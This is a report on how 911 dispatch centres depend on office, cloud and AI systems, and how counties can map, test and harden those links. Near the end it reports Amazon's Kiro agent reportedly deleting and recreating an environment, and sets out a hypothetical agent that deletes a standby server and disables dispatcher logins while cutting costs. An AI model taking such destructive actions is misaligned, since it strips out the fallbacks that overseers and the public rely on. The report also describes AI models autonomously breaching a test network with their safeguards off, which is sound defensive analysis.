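| Delete the dependency | Billing checks its permissions once per run | A small change to the program | Billing misses a permission withdrawn during the run |
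| Move to a suitable system | Call centres get their own small directory | Buying, securing and staffing it | A former employee stays in one directory after leaving the other |
| Make it optional | Dispatch computers accept stored logins | Setting up and testing every desk | Old passwords keep working |
| Separate the networks | Dispatch gets its own firewall | Equipment and people to run it | Useful data stops arriving, or someone opens an unrecorded shortcut |
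| Duplicate with a different supplier | Centre B runs different security software | A second contract, more training | The switch fails, or staff make mistakes on the less familiar system |
| Accept it and prepare a fallback | Paper forms, help from a neighbour | Practice time | Paper cannot keep up on a busy night |

The order reflects how much can still go wrong after each fix. A deleted link cannot fail, but a paper fallback depends on people who may not have used it for years. Price can change the order, though. A supervisor can print the staff roster every evening for a few cents, so it makes little sense to pay a programmer to remove the need for the electronic roster.

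The billing run is easy to fix. A programmer can move the permission check to the start of the run, so that it happens once instead of once per customer. If the county has 60,000 customers (an invented figure), this eliminates 59,999 requests a month and the six lost hours they cause. If the billing supplier refuses to make the change, the technology department can limit how many requests the directory accepts from any one program. Finding the right limit takes some trial and error, but it would also restrain any other program that sends too many requests. Rescheduling the run is the weakest fix, because somebody may later move it back.

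To keep new dependencies from undoing this work, Google sorts its services into clearly bounded groups, which Klein and Klein call failure domains. A new service may depend only on services that are at least as reliable as it is. One group has few dependencies, none of them circular, so engineers can start it first after a major failure and use it to restart the rest. In the county, that group would hold the dispatch software, its clock, its logins and the passwords for repairing them, and nothing in the group should need an office system.

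### Stored logins and what they cost

A separate directory for the call centres would take months to buy and set up, while stored logins are quicker. After a successful sign-in, a computer can keep a scrambled record of the password and use it to check later sign-ins without contacting the directory.

Suppose stored logins let dispatchers work through 95% of the directory's downtime. The directory is unavailable 0.001 of the time, so it now stops the service for

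0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

of the time. Both centres are also down together, through their own faults, for 0.000001 of the time. The service's unavailability is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.00005) × (1 − 0.000001) ≈ 0.000051.

The expected loss is about 27 minutes a year, down from about 8.8 hours. These figures assume that both centres stop whenever the directory does. If the centres need the directory only at shift changes, and it fails for an hour at a time, the expected loss falls from about 33 minutes a year to about two.

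The result depends heavily on the 95% coverage. At 80% coverage, the county would lose an hour and three quarters a year. Coverage would need to reach 99% to bring the directory close to the five minutes that Google's ten-times rule allows. The people missing from the stored records are new dispatchers, anyone who has just changed a password, and anyone at an unfamiliar desk. Windows normally keeps records for only the last ten people who signed in to a computer, so a computer shared by 24 dispatchers will have dropped most of their records unless someone raises the limit.

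The plan can still fail in two ways. A stored login may open the computer but not the dispatch software, if the software makes its own check with the directory. The county should ask the supplier whether it does. The computer also uses its stored records only after it gives up on the directory. During a billing overload the directory still replies, but slowly, and a dispatcher whose computer waits several minutes for each reply still can't work. The county should therefore set a short limit on how long the computer waits.

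Stored logins also weaken security. A thief with a stolen computer can try millions of passwords against its stored logins, because the directory can't lock the account after a few wrong guesses. A dismissed dispatcher could unplug a computer from the network and sign in, because the computer couldn't check whether the account had been disabled. If four dispatchers leave each year and stored logins last 30 days, some former employee's password could still work on an unplugged computer for up to 120 days a year. A seven-day limit would cut that to 28 days. That limit would cover a 26-hour directory failure but not a two-week shutdown like Suffolk County's.

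The county could reasonably choose 30 days and delete a departing employee's records by hand on their last day. It should allow stored logins only on encrypted computers in the locked dispatch room, and never for administrators, because their passwords give access to everything else.

### When a failed check should let a request through

A stored login is a compromise between a check that fails open and one that fails closed. For other checks, the county has to choose between the two by comparing the harm from wrongly accepting requests with the harm from wrongly refusing them.

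In an invented example, a filter that screens out hoax calls breaks down for an hour, during which 200 calls arrive, ten of them hoaxes. If the filter fails open and lets every call through, call-takers waste time on ten calls, but if it fails closed and blocks them all, 190 people with real emergencies get no answer. For a technician's remote access to the dispatch server, failing closed is safer. Refusing access delays a repair until the technician can drive to the site, while opening it could let a stranger delete every incident on the screen.

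| Check that has failed | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Credit or quota | Let the request through and settle the bill later |
| Validity of a caller's address | Let the call through and mark the address as unconfirmed |
| Dispatcher's login | Use the stored record |
| Technician's remote login | Block |
| Authenticity of a software update | Block, since the old version still works |
| Firewall in front of the emergency network | Let calls from known carriers through and block everything else |

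The firewall entry is the hardest to put into practice, because a crashed firewall may be unable to separate calls from other traffic. Giving the carriers' traffic a second route may be the only way to do it.

Attackers can exploit a check that fails open by breaking it on purpose. The county can limit that risk by raising an alarm whenever requests go through unchecked, recording each one, and giving it only the access it needs.

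### Cutting off the offices and keeping dispatch running

Separating networks usually becomes a priority after an attack. When ransomware hit Dallas in 2023 and police lost their dispatch software, council member Cara Mendelsohn suggested that public safety systems might need to be separate from the city's, according to American City & County's *Dallas ransomware attack shuts down systems*. Suffolk County got a separate firewall for police dispatch only after it had shut everything down. A county can prepare the same separation in advance:

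1. List every connection between the dispatch and office networks, and write down what dispatchers lose when each one closes.
2. Run all of them through one firewall that the call centre controls.
3. Put logins, a clock and a printer on the dispatch side.
4. Name the people who may order the cut at 3 a.m. without asking anyone else.
5. Agree what technicians must check before they reopen each connection.

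Dispatchers will notice the loss of some connections immediately, such as the one they use to look up licence plates. Other connections need a replacement before the firewall blocks them. Technicians often repair dispatch equipment from their office computers, so cutting the connection can lock them out of that equipment. Australian phone companies face the same problem on a larger scale, and a revised industry code registered by ACMA (2025) requires them to keep remote access to their network management tools, with enough spare routes to use those tools even if the core network fails. The county could give its technicians a separate internet line, which should stay disconnected until they need it because an intruder could also use it.

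The plan needs a rehearsal, in which staff close the firewall for an hour on a quiet morning while dispatchers work normally and note anything that stops working. The first rehearsal will probably reveal connections missing from the map. Once dispatch can run for weeks with the firewall closed, officials can disconnect the offices at the first sign of an intruder without interrupting dispatch.

### Updates for emergency systems come last

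A bad update does less damage if the county installs it on a few office computers first. The county could update the technology department on Monday, the other offices on Wednesday, the call centres' training room on Friday, centre B a week later and centre A a week after that. The two centres should never receive an update on the same day, and centre A should wait until centre B has got through a busy evening and a full restart.

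Somebody has to make sure that changes go out in stages. On 2 August 2024, a contractor in Washington, DC, meant to send a change to a few test devices but sent it to all of them, and the 911 centre's dispatch software stopped, according to Fox 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage*. The city has since said it will put the dispatch software on its own server. The county could also manage dispatch computers through a separate account, so that no single command can reach both them and the office computers. It should also ask each supplier whether any files bypass the schedule, as CrowdStrike's did.

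Some faults take longer to appear than any schedule can allow for. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the outage to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped the database from properly emptying its "recycle bin" of deleted data. On the busiest night of the year, the process that managed the bin used up the system's resources. Monitoring the database's growth and spare capacity might have caught the fault, but staged installation would not have.

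Updating emergency systems last leaves known security flaws open for longer, and the attack on Suffolk County began with such a flaw. The county needs to limit the delay, perhaps to three weeks for routine updates. If criminals are already using a flaw, staff can shorten each stage to a few hours, but should still update one call centre before the other.

### A different supplier, and a backup that made things worse

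On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, Strathcona County in Alberta was able to answer 911 calls for some of its neighbours because it did not use CrowdStrike (Strathcona County, 2024). The municipalities had already agreed to cover for one another, and the mayor, Rod Frank, said another would do the same for Strathcona next time. This is good evidence that a neighbour with different software can help when identical backups would all crash. It is weaker evidence of how much help a neighbour can give, because the county did not report how many calls it took. There is also no sign that the municipalities chose different security software on purpose. Partners in such an agreement should compare their main suppliers, because otherwise they may end up with the same software at the next contract renewal.

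The usual objection to backups is that they add equipment and procedures that can also fail. Britain's 999 service had such a failure on Sunday 25 June 2023. A wrong setting in a file on BT's server made operators' computers restart when a call arrived, though some calls still got through. BT's staff could not find the cause and tried to switch to the backup platform, but the first attempt failed and the partial outage became total.

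Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) attributes BT's initial failure to move 999 calls to its backup system to poorly written instructions and a team that did not know the procedure. When BT did move the calls, the backup struggled with the demand. Nearly 14,000 call attempts failed over ten and a half hours, although the emergency services did not confirm any case of serious harm. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) puts the total outage at about an hour and concludes that BT lacked clearly defined and tested procedures.

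A switch can indeed do harm, but the county can estimate how much. Without centre B, faults at centre A would leave callers without an answer for about 8.8 hours a year. With B as a backup, that falls to about 53 minutes if one in ten switches to B fails and is not fixed before A recovers. The backup therefore saves almost eight hours a year and is worth having unless the switching equipment adds more than that in new outages. A simple switch that staff use often should stay well below this. Automatic equipment that every call must pass through might not, because its faults would stop calls even when both centres work.

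BT's experience also bears on when to switch to a backup. Suppose half of all calls still get through, the backup can carry 80% of all calls, and a failed switch would stop every call for as long as the present fault would have lasted. Switching then increases the expected number of answered calls only if its chance of working is above 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63%. A practised team can expect to beat that, but a team reading unfamiliar instructions on a Sunday morning may not, and might do better to keep looking for the fault for a while.

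### How much paper slows a response

Dispatchers fall back on paper when no other remedy works. No study appears to have measured how much later crews arrive when a dispatch centre loses its software. The closest evidence comes from London, whose ambulance service worked on paper under very different conditions in January and April 2017.

Early on New Year's Day, London's ambulance service received more than 2,500 emergency calls in six hours, compared with 700 to 800 on a normal night. The paper system could not keep up. Neighbouring services were also busy and could give only limited help, so London had calls redirected automatically, and other agencies answered 494 of them. Engineers restarted the software within 90 minutes, but staff then had to enter the paper records while calls kept coming, and full recovery took another four hours.

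One patient's treatment may have been delayed. The ambulance service apologised for taking longer to reach him than it should have, and the coroner found that he died of methamphetamine poisoning, according to Westminster Extra's *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve*. The inquest heard that resuscitation succeeds in only 9% of cardiac arrests on London's streets, so a faster ambulance might not have saved him.

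On 26 April London Ambulance Service deliberately switched to paper overnight to install an update. The update failed, and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 the next afternoon. The service found no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. It was judging its own performance and did not publish the timings, but the contrast with January is plausible. If that April morning was typical, staff were handling about 240 calls an hour, compared with more than 400 at New Year. Staff using paper seem to keep up until calls reach some limit and then fall behind quickly, and each centre has to find its own limit.

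Working on paper can also cause mistakes that a count of answered calls would miss. During the outage in Washington, DC, call-takers wrote on four-part forms, and runners carried the copies to police, fire and ambulance dispatchers. When a five-month-old baby stopped breathing, dispatchers assigned a transport unit, Medic 31, without knowing that it was already on another call. The crew treating the baby learned this more than 11 minutes later. A police officer had arrived within seconds of the dispatch and an ambulance in under five minutes, so Fox 5 DC's timeline does not show that the mistake changed the outcome. The city promised to track available crews better.

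In Dallas, police and the leaders of the police and fire associations disagreed about the effect of the ransomware attack. Fox 4 News' *City of Dallas impacted by ransomware attack, police computer dispatch system down* reports that police said there was no delay in receiving or dispatching 911 calls. The association leaders told Government Technology that responses had slowed, and one said crews were missing calls because the radio was so busy. The city had reason to reassure residents, the associations had reason to complain about conditions, and neither side gave measurements.

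*Prehospital time indicators before and after the implementation of an electronic information* (Ghanbari, Shikhi and colleagues, 2025) compared 450 ambulance records from a paper system in Iran with 450 from the electronic system that replaced it. Average response times in the city were 8.1 minutes on paper and 11 minutes with the new system. This doesn't show that paper would work as well for dispatchers who suddenly lose their software. The crews in the study used paper every day and were still learning the computers, while those dispatchers would be used to the software and out of practice with paper.

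### Ready for hours, less ready for weeks

Many current dispatchers have never worked any other way. In *Over-reliant and underprepared*, Connor, Crooks and Shandler (2026) interviewed eight senior officials from US fire, ambulance and emergency management agencies. They asked about each agency's plans, then asked how it would respond to an imagined terrorist attack in which false reports first drew crews away from the target, a flood of bogus calls then blocked 911, and the attackers finally jammed radios at one of the sites.

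All eight had some kind of plan for continuing to work, and six described dispatchers switching to pen and paper. They were confident about short failures, which most had experienced, but more worried about longer ones. Three said newer staff did not know the older methods, and one recalled that when ransomware hit a dispatch system, probably no dispatcher still working there had ever used the old cards. Only one agency had practised handling a technical failure during an incident. Connor and colleagues conclude that agencies are prepared for short disruptions but likely to struggle with long ones, or with a cyberattack that coincides with a physical attack.

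The eight agencies interviewed also depended on business software. They used 15 different cloud programs for work such as staffing, stock control and incident reports. Four had been affected by the same ransomware attack on a staffing software supplier and had gone back to paper for staffing. One managed with old records that it had been about to destroy.

Eight interviews cannot show how common these weaknesses are among more than 78,000 US emergency agencies. Even if the researchers had chosen the eight at random, four out of eight would be consistent with a true share from about 16% to 84%. They instead approached agencies in large cities and likely terrorist targets, and only agencies in the West and South took part. No police officials agreed to an interview. The officials were also predicting their own agencies' performance, which is weaker evidence than observing it. The study is most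 useful as a list of weaknesses to test for.

The officials disagreed about whether to rely on written procedures or front-line staff's judgement. Kerry Schott's review of the Optus outage favoured a small trained team that can adapt, rather than a large manual. Surfing Complexity praised this recommendation but criticised most of the review. BT's failed switch suggests that a centre needs both written procedures and staff judgement.

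### Four tests for the county

Each test starts small, at a quiet time, with extra staff on duty. One person is responsible for stopping it if a condition agreed beforehand is met, such as any caller waiting more than 20 seconds. Before the test, staff confirm that they can undo it within a minute or two, or can work safely until they have undone it. The figures in the table are suggestions for the fictional county.

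| Test | How often | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trial emergency calls | After every change | Every call reaches the right centre with the right location, and the call-taker can ring back |
| Switch to the other centre | Every three months | Calls move within six minutes, staff ring back anyone they missed, and the receiving centre copes with its busiest hour |
| Disable one component | Monthly | Dispatchers keep working, an alarm reaches an engineer, and everything recovers afterwards |
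| Full shift on paper | Each team every two years | Dispatch times stay within the county's limit, the crew board is accurate, and no incident goes missing |

**Trial calls** have to be real emergency calls, since a fault can affect ordinary and emergency calls differently, as it did in the Optus outage (RNZ, 2025). Australian rules in force since November 2025 require carriers to test emergency calls that originate on their networks (Australian Government, 2025). The revised industry code also requires thorough testing of changes that may affect emergency calls.

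The tester agrees a time with the call centre, begins with the words "test call", and hangs up if other callers are waiting. One successful call proves little, since about a quarter of attempts connected during the Optus outage. Five independent calls would all have connected about once in a thousand times. The calls should come from different makes of phone and different carriers, since phones that behave alike would fail or succeed together. If a fault blocks only 5% of attempts, five calls would still miss it more than three times out of four. To find a fault that small, the carrier has to monitor the share of real calls that connect.

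**Switching centres.** The county first moves a few phone lines from A to B, then all of them, while A's staff stay at their desks ready to take the calls back. The people on duty should make the switch by following the written instructions, without help from the engineer who wrote them. The calls should then stay at B through a busy period, because a ten-minute test at dawn would not have revealed that BT's backup was too small. The test should also include switching back, because a county that cannot return to A now depends entirely on B.

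A technician tests the stored logins by blocking one spare desk's connection to the directory and asking each dispatcher on the shift to sign in there. The share who succeed is the county's real coverage, which may be well below 95%. If the result is good, the technician blocks all the desks at centre B while centre A takes the calls. In a later test, the technician makes the directory respond slowly to imitate the billing run. Staff should not disable anything during a storm, an update or a fault at the other centre.

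Dispatchers can practise **working a shift on paper** while the dispatch software keeps running on a few screens and a separate team copies incidents into it. If the paper system falls behind, dispatchers can go back to the software and find an up-to-date record. The shift should include a handover, because details easily get lost when one team passes a pile of forms to the next. London found five takedowns a year hard to sustain, so it planned an average of two and a half, enough to give each of its five shift teams a turn every two years. The reviewers of its New Year failure also recommended practising before big events such as New Year's Eve and the Notting Hill Carnival.

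London's reviewers suggested several improvements that cost almost nothing. Call-takers would get a laminated card showing which boxes on the form they must fill in. A manager would check forms during the shift, while there is still time to correct them. Each form would have its own number, which crews would copy onto the patient's record so that staff could match the two later. In the county, a supervisor could also radio every crew once an hour and compare their answers with the board, which might have revealed Washington's mistake about Medic 31.

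The test ends only when the records are complete. *Dispatch Center CAD System Failure Procedures* (Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office, 2019) tells dispatchers to enter the calls and times from an outage into the software once it works again. In the county's test, a supervisor compares the number of paper forms with the number of new entries and looks for any missing form, because it may belong to someone still waiting for help.

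## AI systems as dependencies and as sources of failure

AI assistants now answer some calls at several US call centres, and Amazon lets AI agents change some of its own systems. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal in many steps, using other programs and changing files or settings. No AI fault in business software is known to have disabled an emergency call centre, but this is limited reassurance because agents with this kind of access are new and companies seldom publish everything they know about an outage.

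Two call-centre failures in autumn 2026 do not appear to have involved AI. In October the dispatch software in Oakland, California, froze, and the centre lost its phone lines and internet, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). Losing all three at once suggests a fault in something they share, such as a network or a power supply. In November a 90-minute phone failure in Chicago may have left hundreds of emergency calls unanswered. Officials said the cause was neither a cyberattack nor the city's new dispatch system, which was not yet in use, according to Focal News' *Chicago 911 Phone Outage Leaves Hundreds of Calls Unanswered* (2026).

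### What AI does in call centres

Most emergency call centres also run a non-emergency line, where people report fallen trees or ask which company towed their car. In 2022 the centre in Arlington County, Virginia, handled 264,414 administrative calls and 78,552 calls to 911, according to *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, a paper by Kane, the centre's operations manager. Staff recorded 19,318 vehicle tows and 839 cardiac arrests that year.

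In spring 2023, Arlington moved its non-emergency number to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The AWS system answers each call, tells anyone with an emergency to hang up and dial 911, and asks the others why they are calling. For about 30 days it only collected their replies, which staff grouped by meaning. It now compares each new reply with those groups. If it finds a match and the caller agrees, it texts a link to the right web page and ends the call. Callers who decline wait in the queue to speak to a person. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the system redirected about 285 calls a day.

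Some other centres have gone further, and others are just starting. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant was handling up to 40% of administrative-line calls by March 2025, according to CISA (2025). An assistant in Lake County, Indiana, took more than 35,000 calls within months, CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports. The Salt Lake Valley centre in Utah planned to start using one on 4 December 2026, with dispatchers still answering 911 calls, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. These figures don't show how often the assistants misunderstood callers, and Kane gives no error rate for Arlington either.

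New Orleans uses an AI tool made by Carbyne to answer some 911 calls. The tool can take a call only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give an update, and if not, it passes the call to a person, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). The obvious danger is that the tool mistakes a second crash on the same stretch of road for the first. The agency said it had safeguards to ensure callers could reach a person.

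| Task | Example | What staff can do if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| Answering non-emergency calls | Arlington, Lake County | Answer the calls themselves, if the calls still reach them |
| Screening repeat reports of a crash | New Orleans | Leave callers in the queue for a person |
| Speaking other languages on the non-emergency line | Westcomm, Massachusetts | Bring in a telephone interpreter |
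| Transcribing calls | Sold by several suppliers | Take notes and replay the recording |
| Reviewing calls and training staff | Milwaukee | Have supervisors listen to a sample |

Westcomm, a regional dispatch centre, announced a phased start in August 2026 to using AI for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Milwaukee's software evaluates 911 call-takers, according to Jannene's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). A centre could lose that software for a month without any caller noticing, but losing live translation matters within seconds if the call-taker and the caller share no language.

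### When the assistant stops

If just the AI part of Arlington's system failed and its calls went to staff, they would have 285 more calls to answer over 24 hours. At three minutes each, that is about 14 hours of work, which the centre could probably handle for a while.

A complete failure at AWS could be worse, because every non-emergency call goes to AWS before it reaches a person. Callers might hear nothing, and some would dial 911 instead. If one in ten callers did this, the centre would receive about 72 extra 911 calls a day, a third more than usual, based on the 2022 figures. Kane describes no fallback for this. A phone company can normally redirect a number to a centre's own lines, but somebody has to arrange this in advance and notice when the system fails.

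Arlington first used the system during a violent windstorm, when the centre was flooded with calls about fallen trees and power cuts. An assistant is most useful on a day like that, so losing it then would do the most harm.

A fallback that worked in the first year may fail in the third because staffing has fallen, even if nobody has changed any equipment. Lake County turned to AI during a critical staffing shortage. If an assistant takes 40% of a centre's administrative calls and the centre leaves posts empty as a result, losing the assistant would give the remaining staff two thirds more of these calls to handle.

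The supplier named on the contract may not run the computers or the AI model. A centre in Weber County, Utah, has tested a Motorola Solutions assistant, which the company describes as a cloud service. Such a service may rent its model from a second company, which may rent computers from a third. In October 2025 a 15-hour AWS outage took many customers' apps and websites offline, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a Financial Times article. A hypothetical call centre with an assistant on AWS and an OpenAI product as its backup could have lost both that day. A county can check for this shared dependency by asking each supplier whose model and whose cloud it uses. It should also read those companies' published outage histories before it signs.

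A court could also stop an assistant that works perfectly. In October 2026 a union in Onondaga County, New York, sued to prevent the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls, according to *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (2026). This legal exposure is a logical dependency that also belongs on the map.

The centre needs the same test for all these failures. It switches the assistant off for a busy hour, checks that non-emergency calls reach a person, and measures how long 911 callers wait.

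### An AI agent and a billing tool

In December 2025, some AWS customers in China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows their spending. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which led to a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon rejected that account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

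The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Two people normally have to approve such an agent's changes. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake*, Kiro had inherited its operator's high-level permissions, and a configuration error broadened its access further. Amazon is right that the permissions were wrong and that a person with them could have deleted the same system, but that does not show that a person would have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement gives no error rates for people or agents.

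Amazon has since required peer review for access to its live systems, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. This is sensible under either account of the outage.

A second dispute concerns a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the phrase before a March 2026 meeting about the outages. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw both versions. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. It said an engineer in that one incident had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

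Amazon has an interest in defending tools it sells, while the deleted phrase shows only what someone at the company believed at one point. Even by Amazon's account, an AI agent helped cause an outage without changing anything itself. Old instructions can also cause outages without AI, as Optus found when engineers followed a procedure from 2022. An agent makes the mistake harder to spot because the engineer sees a new, confidently worded answer and may never see the date of the document it came from.

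Both incidents affected business systems, and neither account mentions an emergency service, so they are neither direct chains nor shared causes.

### How an agent could carry an error into dispatch

Office systems often stay separate because people have to carry information from one to another. If the billing program wrongly lists a department as closed, a clerk has to read the list and ask a technician to remove the department's logins, and one of them will probably notice that the department is the 911 centre. An AI agent that can read the bills, edit the login directory and change cloud settings removes both chances to catch the error.

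Suppose the fictional county asks such an agent to cut its software costs. To save licence fees, the agent disables 40 logins that nobody has used for 60 days. Twelve of them belong to part-time dispatchers who come in only for storms. The agent also deletes the rented standby server for dispatch because that server has done almost nothing all year.

Every program in this example works correctly, and the agent does what the county asked. Fallbacks are especially vulnerable to this kind of tidying because a good fallback looks wasteful until staff need it. Nobody at either call centre would notice the damage until the next storm, which could be months away.

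An agent with access to ten systems creates up to 90 one-way routes (ten times nine) by which an error in one system could reach another. The county can add the agent to the dependency map as a single item, with a "can disrupt" arrow to everything it has permission to change, rather than draw every route. A backward trace from the call centres would miss the agent, as it missed the utility billing program.

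Four limits would break most of these routes:

- The agent gets its own account and never borrows an employee's permissions.
- That account can read widely but cannot change anything on the dispatch side of the firewall.
- Deletions wait seven days, during which the system is switched off but recoverable.
- The agent can make only a few changes an hour before a person has to restart it.

The county could also require a person to approve each change, but this offers less protection than it seems to. Three reviewers missed the omission in Optus's firewall plan, even though they had only one plan to read. An employee who receives a hundred requests a day from an agent will soon approve them at a glance. It is better to require approval only for deletions and logins, so that employees get few enough requests to read each one carefully.

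### AI breaks into a simulated company

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks to measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. The hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in an earlier test, the institute did not plant a weak route for models to find.

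The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, typically taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, the institute reported the first time a model had completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

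The result's meaning for a real office depends partly on the conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes.

| Condition | What it means for a real office |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | The public version would refuse or limit much of this work |
| Automated defences ran, but no security team was watching | Real staff might notice the attack and stop it |
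| A setup error gave the models extra access inside the network, though no logins | The test shows more about spreading through a network than about getting in |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | An attacker has fewer ways in but less to search |
| The network followed many recommended practices | Some real offices would be easier to attack |

The result is strong evidence that a model can spread through a well-built network without human help, but weaker evidence that it could get in from outside or avoid a team looking for it. The institute plans to test both separately. It also describes the results as a minimum, because the models may be able to do more than the test required.

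### Offices that were not worth attacking

Criminals do not need the strongest AI models. In September 2026, companies were repairing their software at a record pace, but attacks had not risen to match, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using cheap models, some of them openly available, and software designed for testing defences. They exploited no new weaknesses, but their tools searched faster and more thoroughly than a person would and cost little to run against many targets at once.

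Low cost changes which targets are worth attacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a small county's offices has a one in ten chance of earning $50,000, so that it is worth $5,000 on average. A skilled team that costs $20,000 would lose money on it and look for a richer victim. At $500 the attack pays, as it does against every similar county. A large bank was worth attacking at either price, and has a security team to show for it. The new victims are therefore mostly organisations that had relied on being too small to bother with. (The institute's $168 covers only the use of the model, so a real attack would cost more.)

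A county clerk's office, one of those victims, may share a network with police dispatch. An attacker who wants a ransom for property records could disrupt the 911 centre without knowing it exists. Officials who cannot tell how far the intruder has got may disconnect everything, as happened in Suffolk County. Tools that search exhaustively are also good at finding the kinds of weakness the Suffolk hackers used, such as an unpatched flaw or a folder of passwords. When AI models reached real companies' systems during security tests in summer 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

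Faster attacks would also leave defenders less time to react. Suffolk's staff had months to notice the hackers, but an attack that takes 15 hours can start at 6 p.m. on a Friday and finish at 9 a.m. on Saturday. The NCSC points out that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, although future ones may not be, and the noise helps only where somebody reads the alerts.

No AI-assisted attack is yet known to have stopped emergency dispatch. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. The agency wants organisations to spend more on security, but the rise it reported in November supports its forecast. It also says standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. For a county with little money, the best places to start are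 the office systems that share a network or login with dispatch, however minor they are, and the firewall that would let dispatch run without them.

### Maps drawn by AI

An AI model can also help a county find these links. It can read program code, a year of logs and a shelf of contracts much faster than a person can, and list the dependencies it finds. It may help most with contracts, because few engineers read them. For example, a model can search every county contract for a clause that lets the supplier suspend an account after 30 days without payment, which belongs on the dependency map.

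The list will contain two kinds of error. The model may invent a link, for example by inferring from similar names that two programs exchange data, or it may miss a real one, such as an undocumented monthly job. Invented links lower precision, the share of listed links that are real, and missed links lower recall, the share of real links that are listed.

Suppose the county's systems have 240 real links and the model lists 200, of which 180 are real. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. If checking a link takes 15 minutes, staff can check the whole list in 50 hours and delete the 20 invented links. That work would not reveal the 60 missing links, and it might make them harder to find, because a list that staff have checked line by line looks complete.

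Published results are a poor guide to what share of its dependencies a county would find. Uber counted the unsafe links its tools found, but that count doesn't show how many they missed. The monitoring tool that recovered every link in an experiment was tested on live traffic, which is a different task from reading a county's old contracts.

The county can measure the model's recall itself. Staff choose 20 links they have already confirmed, including some rarely used ones, and give the model the raw documents without the answers. If the model finds 17, its measured recall is 85%. With only 20 links, the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, but the test is still enough to show whether the county can trust the model's list as more than a first draft.

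Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many links both missed. Suppose staff find 120 links through interviews, the model finds 150 in the documents, and 100 appear on both lists. The model found 100 of the staff's 120, or five sixths. If its 150 links are also five sixths of the total, there are about 180 links. The two lists together contain 170, so about ten are still missing. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If staff and the model both relied on the same outdated diagram, they would miss the same links, and the true number missing would be higher. A model can also repeat a document's mistakes as if they were current facts, as in the case of Amazon's outdated wiki.

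Invented links are easier to control. The county can require the model to cite the exact line of code, log entry or contract clause behind each link. A simple program then checks that the passage exists, and a person checks that it supports the link. Links without this evidence go on the map as "unknown" until someone has asked the system's owner.

The documents need the same protection as the map. If the county sends them to a model supplier, the supplier holds a copy, at least for a time. The county could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, which may be less accurate but keeps the documents in the building. In either case, the model needs only read access. An agent that draws the map should not also have permission to remove links it classifies as unnecessary, since one of them may connect to the standby server.

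## Which systems the law treats as critical

A county can act on its own map of dependencies, but it cannot order a phone company or cloud provider to fix a weakness. Lawmakers can, but they must first decide which systems matter. They may classify by sector, covering every supplier of power or health care, for example, or they may name particular suppliers. They may also classify by effect, covering any system whose failure would stop the service. Most laws mix these methods, and each method misses some systems that have failed.

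### What the 2013 US rules missed

The FCC wrote its first 911 reliability rules in 2013, in response to the windstorm of June 2012. They applied to companies that ran selective routers, location databases or the last telephone exchange before a call centre. Each company had to certify every year what it had done to provide physically separate circuits, backup power and separate monitoring links.

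By 2026 many 911 calls also passed through kinds of companies that barely existed in 2013. Some collect calls from many carriers and carry them across several states. One, Sinch, claims to serve more than 30% of the US population. In its June 2026 order, the FCC found that major multi-state outages had increased during the move to NG911, and that too many had begun in parts of the network that the 2013 rules did not cover. New York's utility regulator told the FCC that outages in major transport networks had taken "significantly longer to identify and understand" because the rules did not cover those networks.

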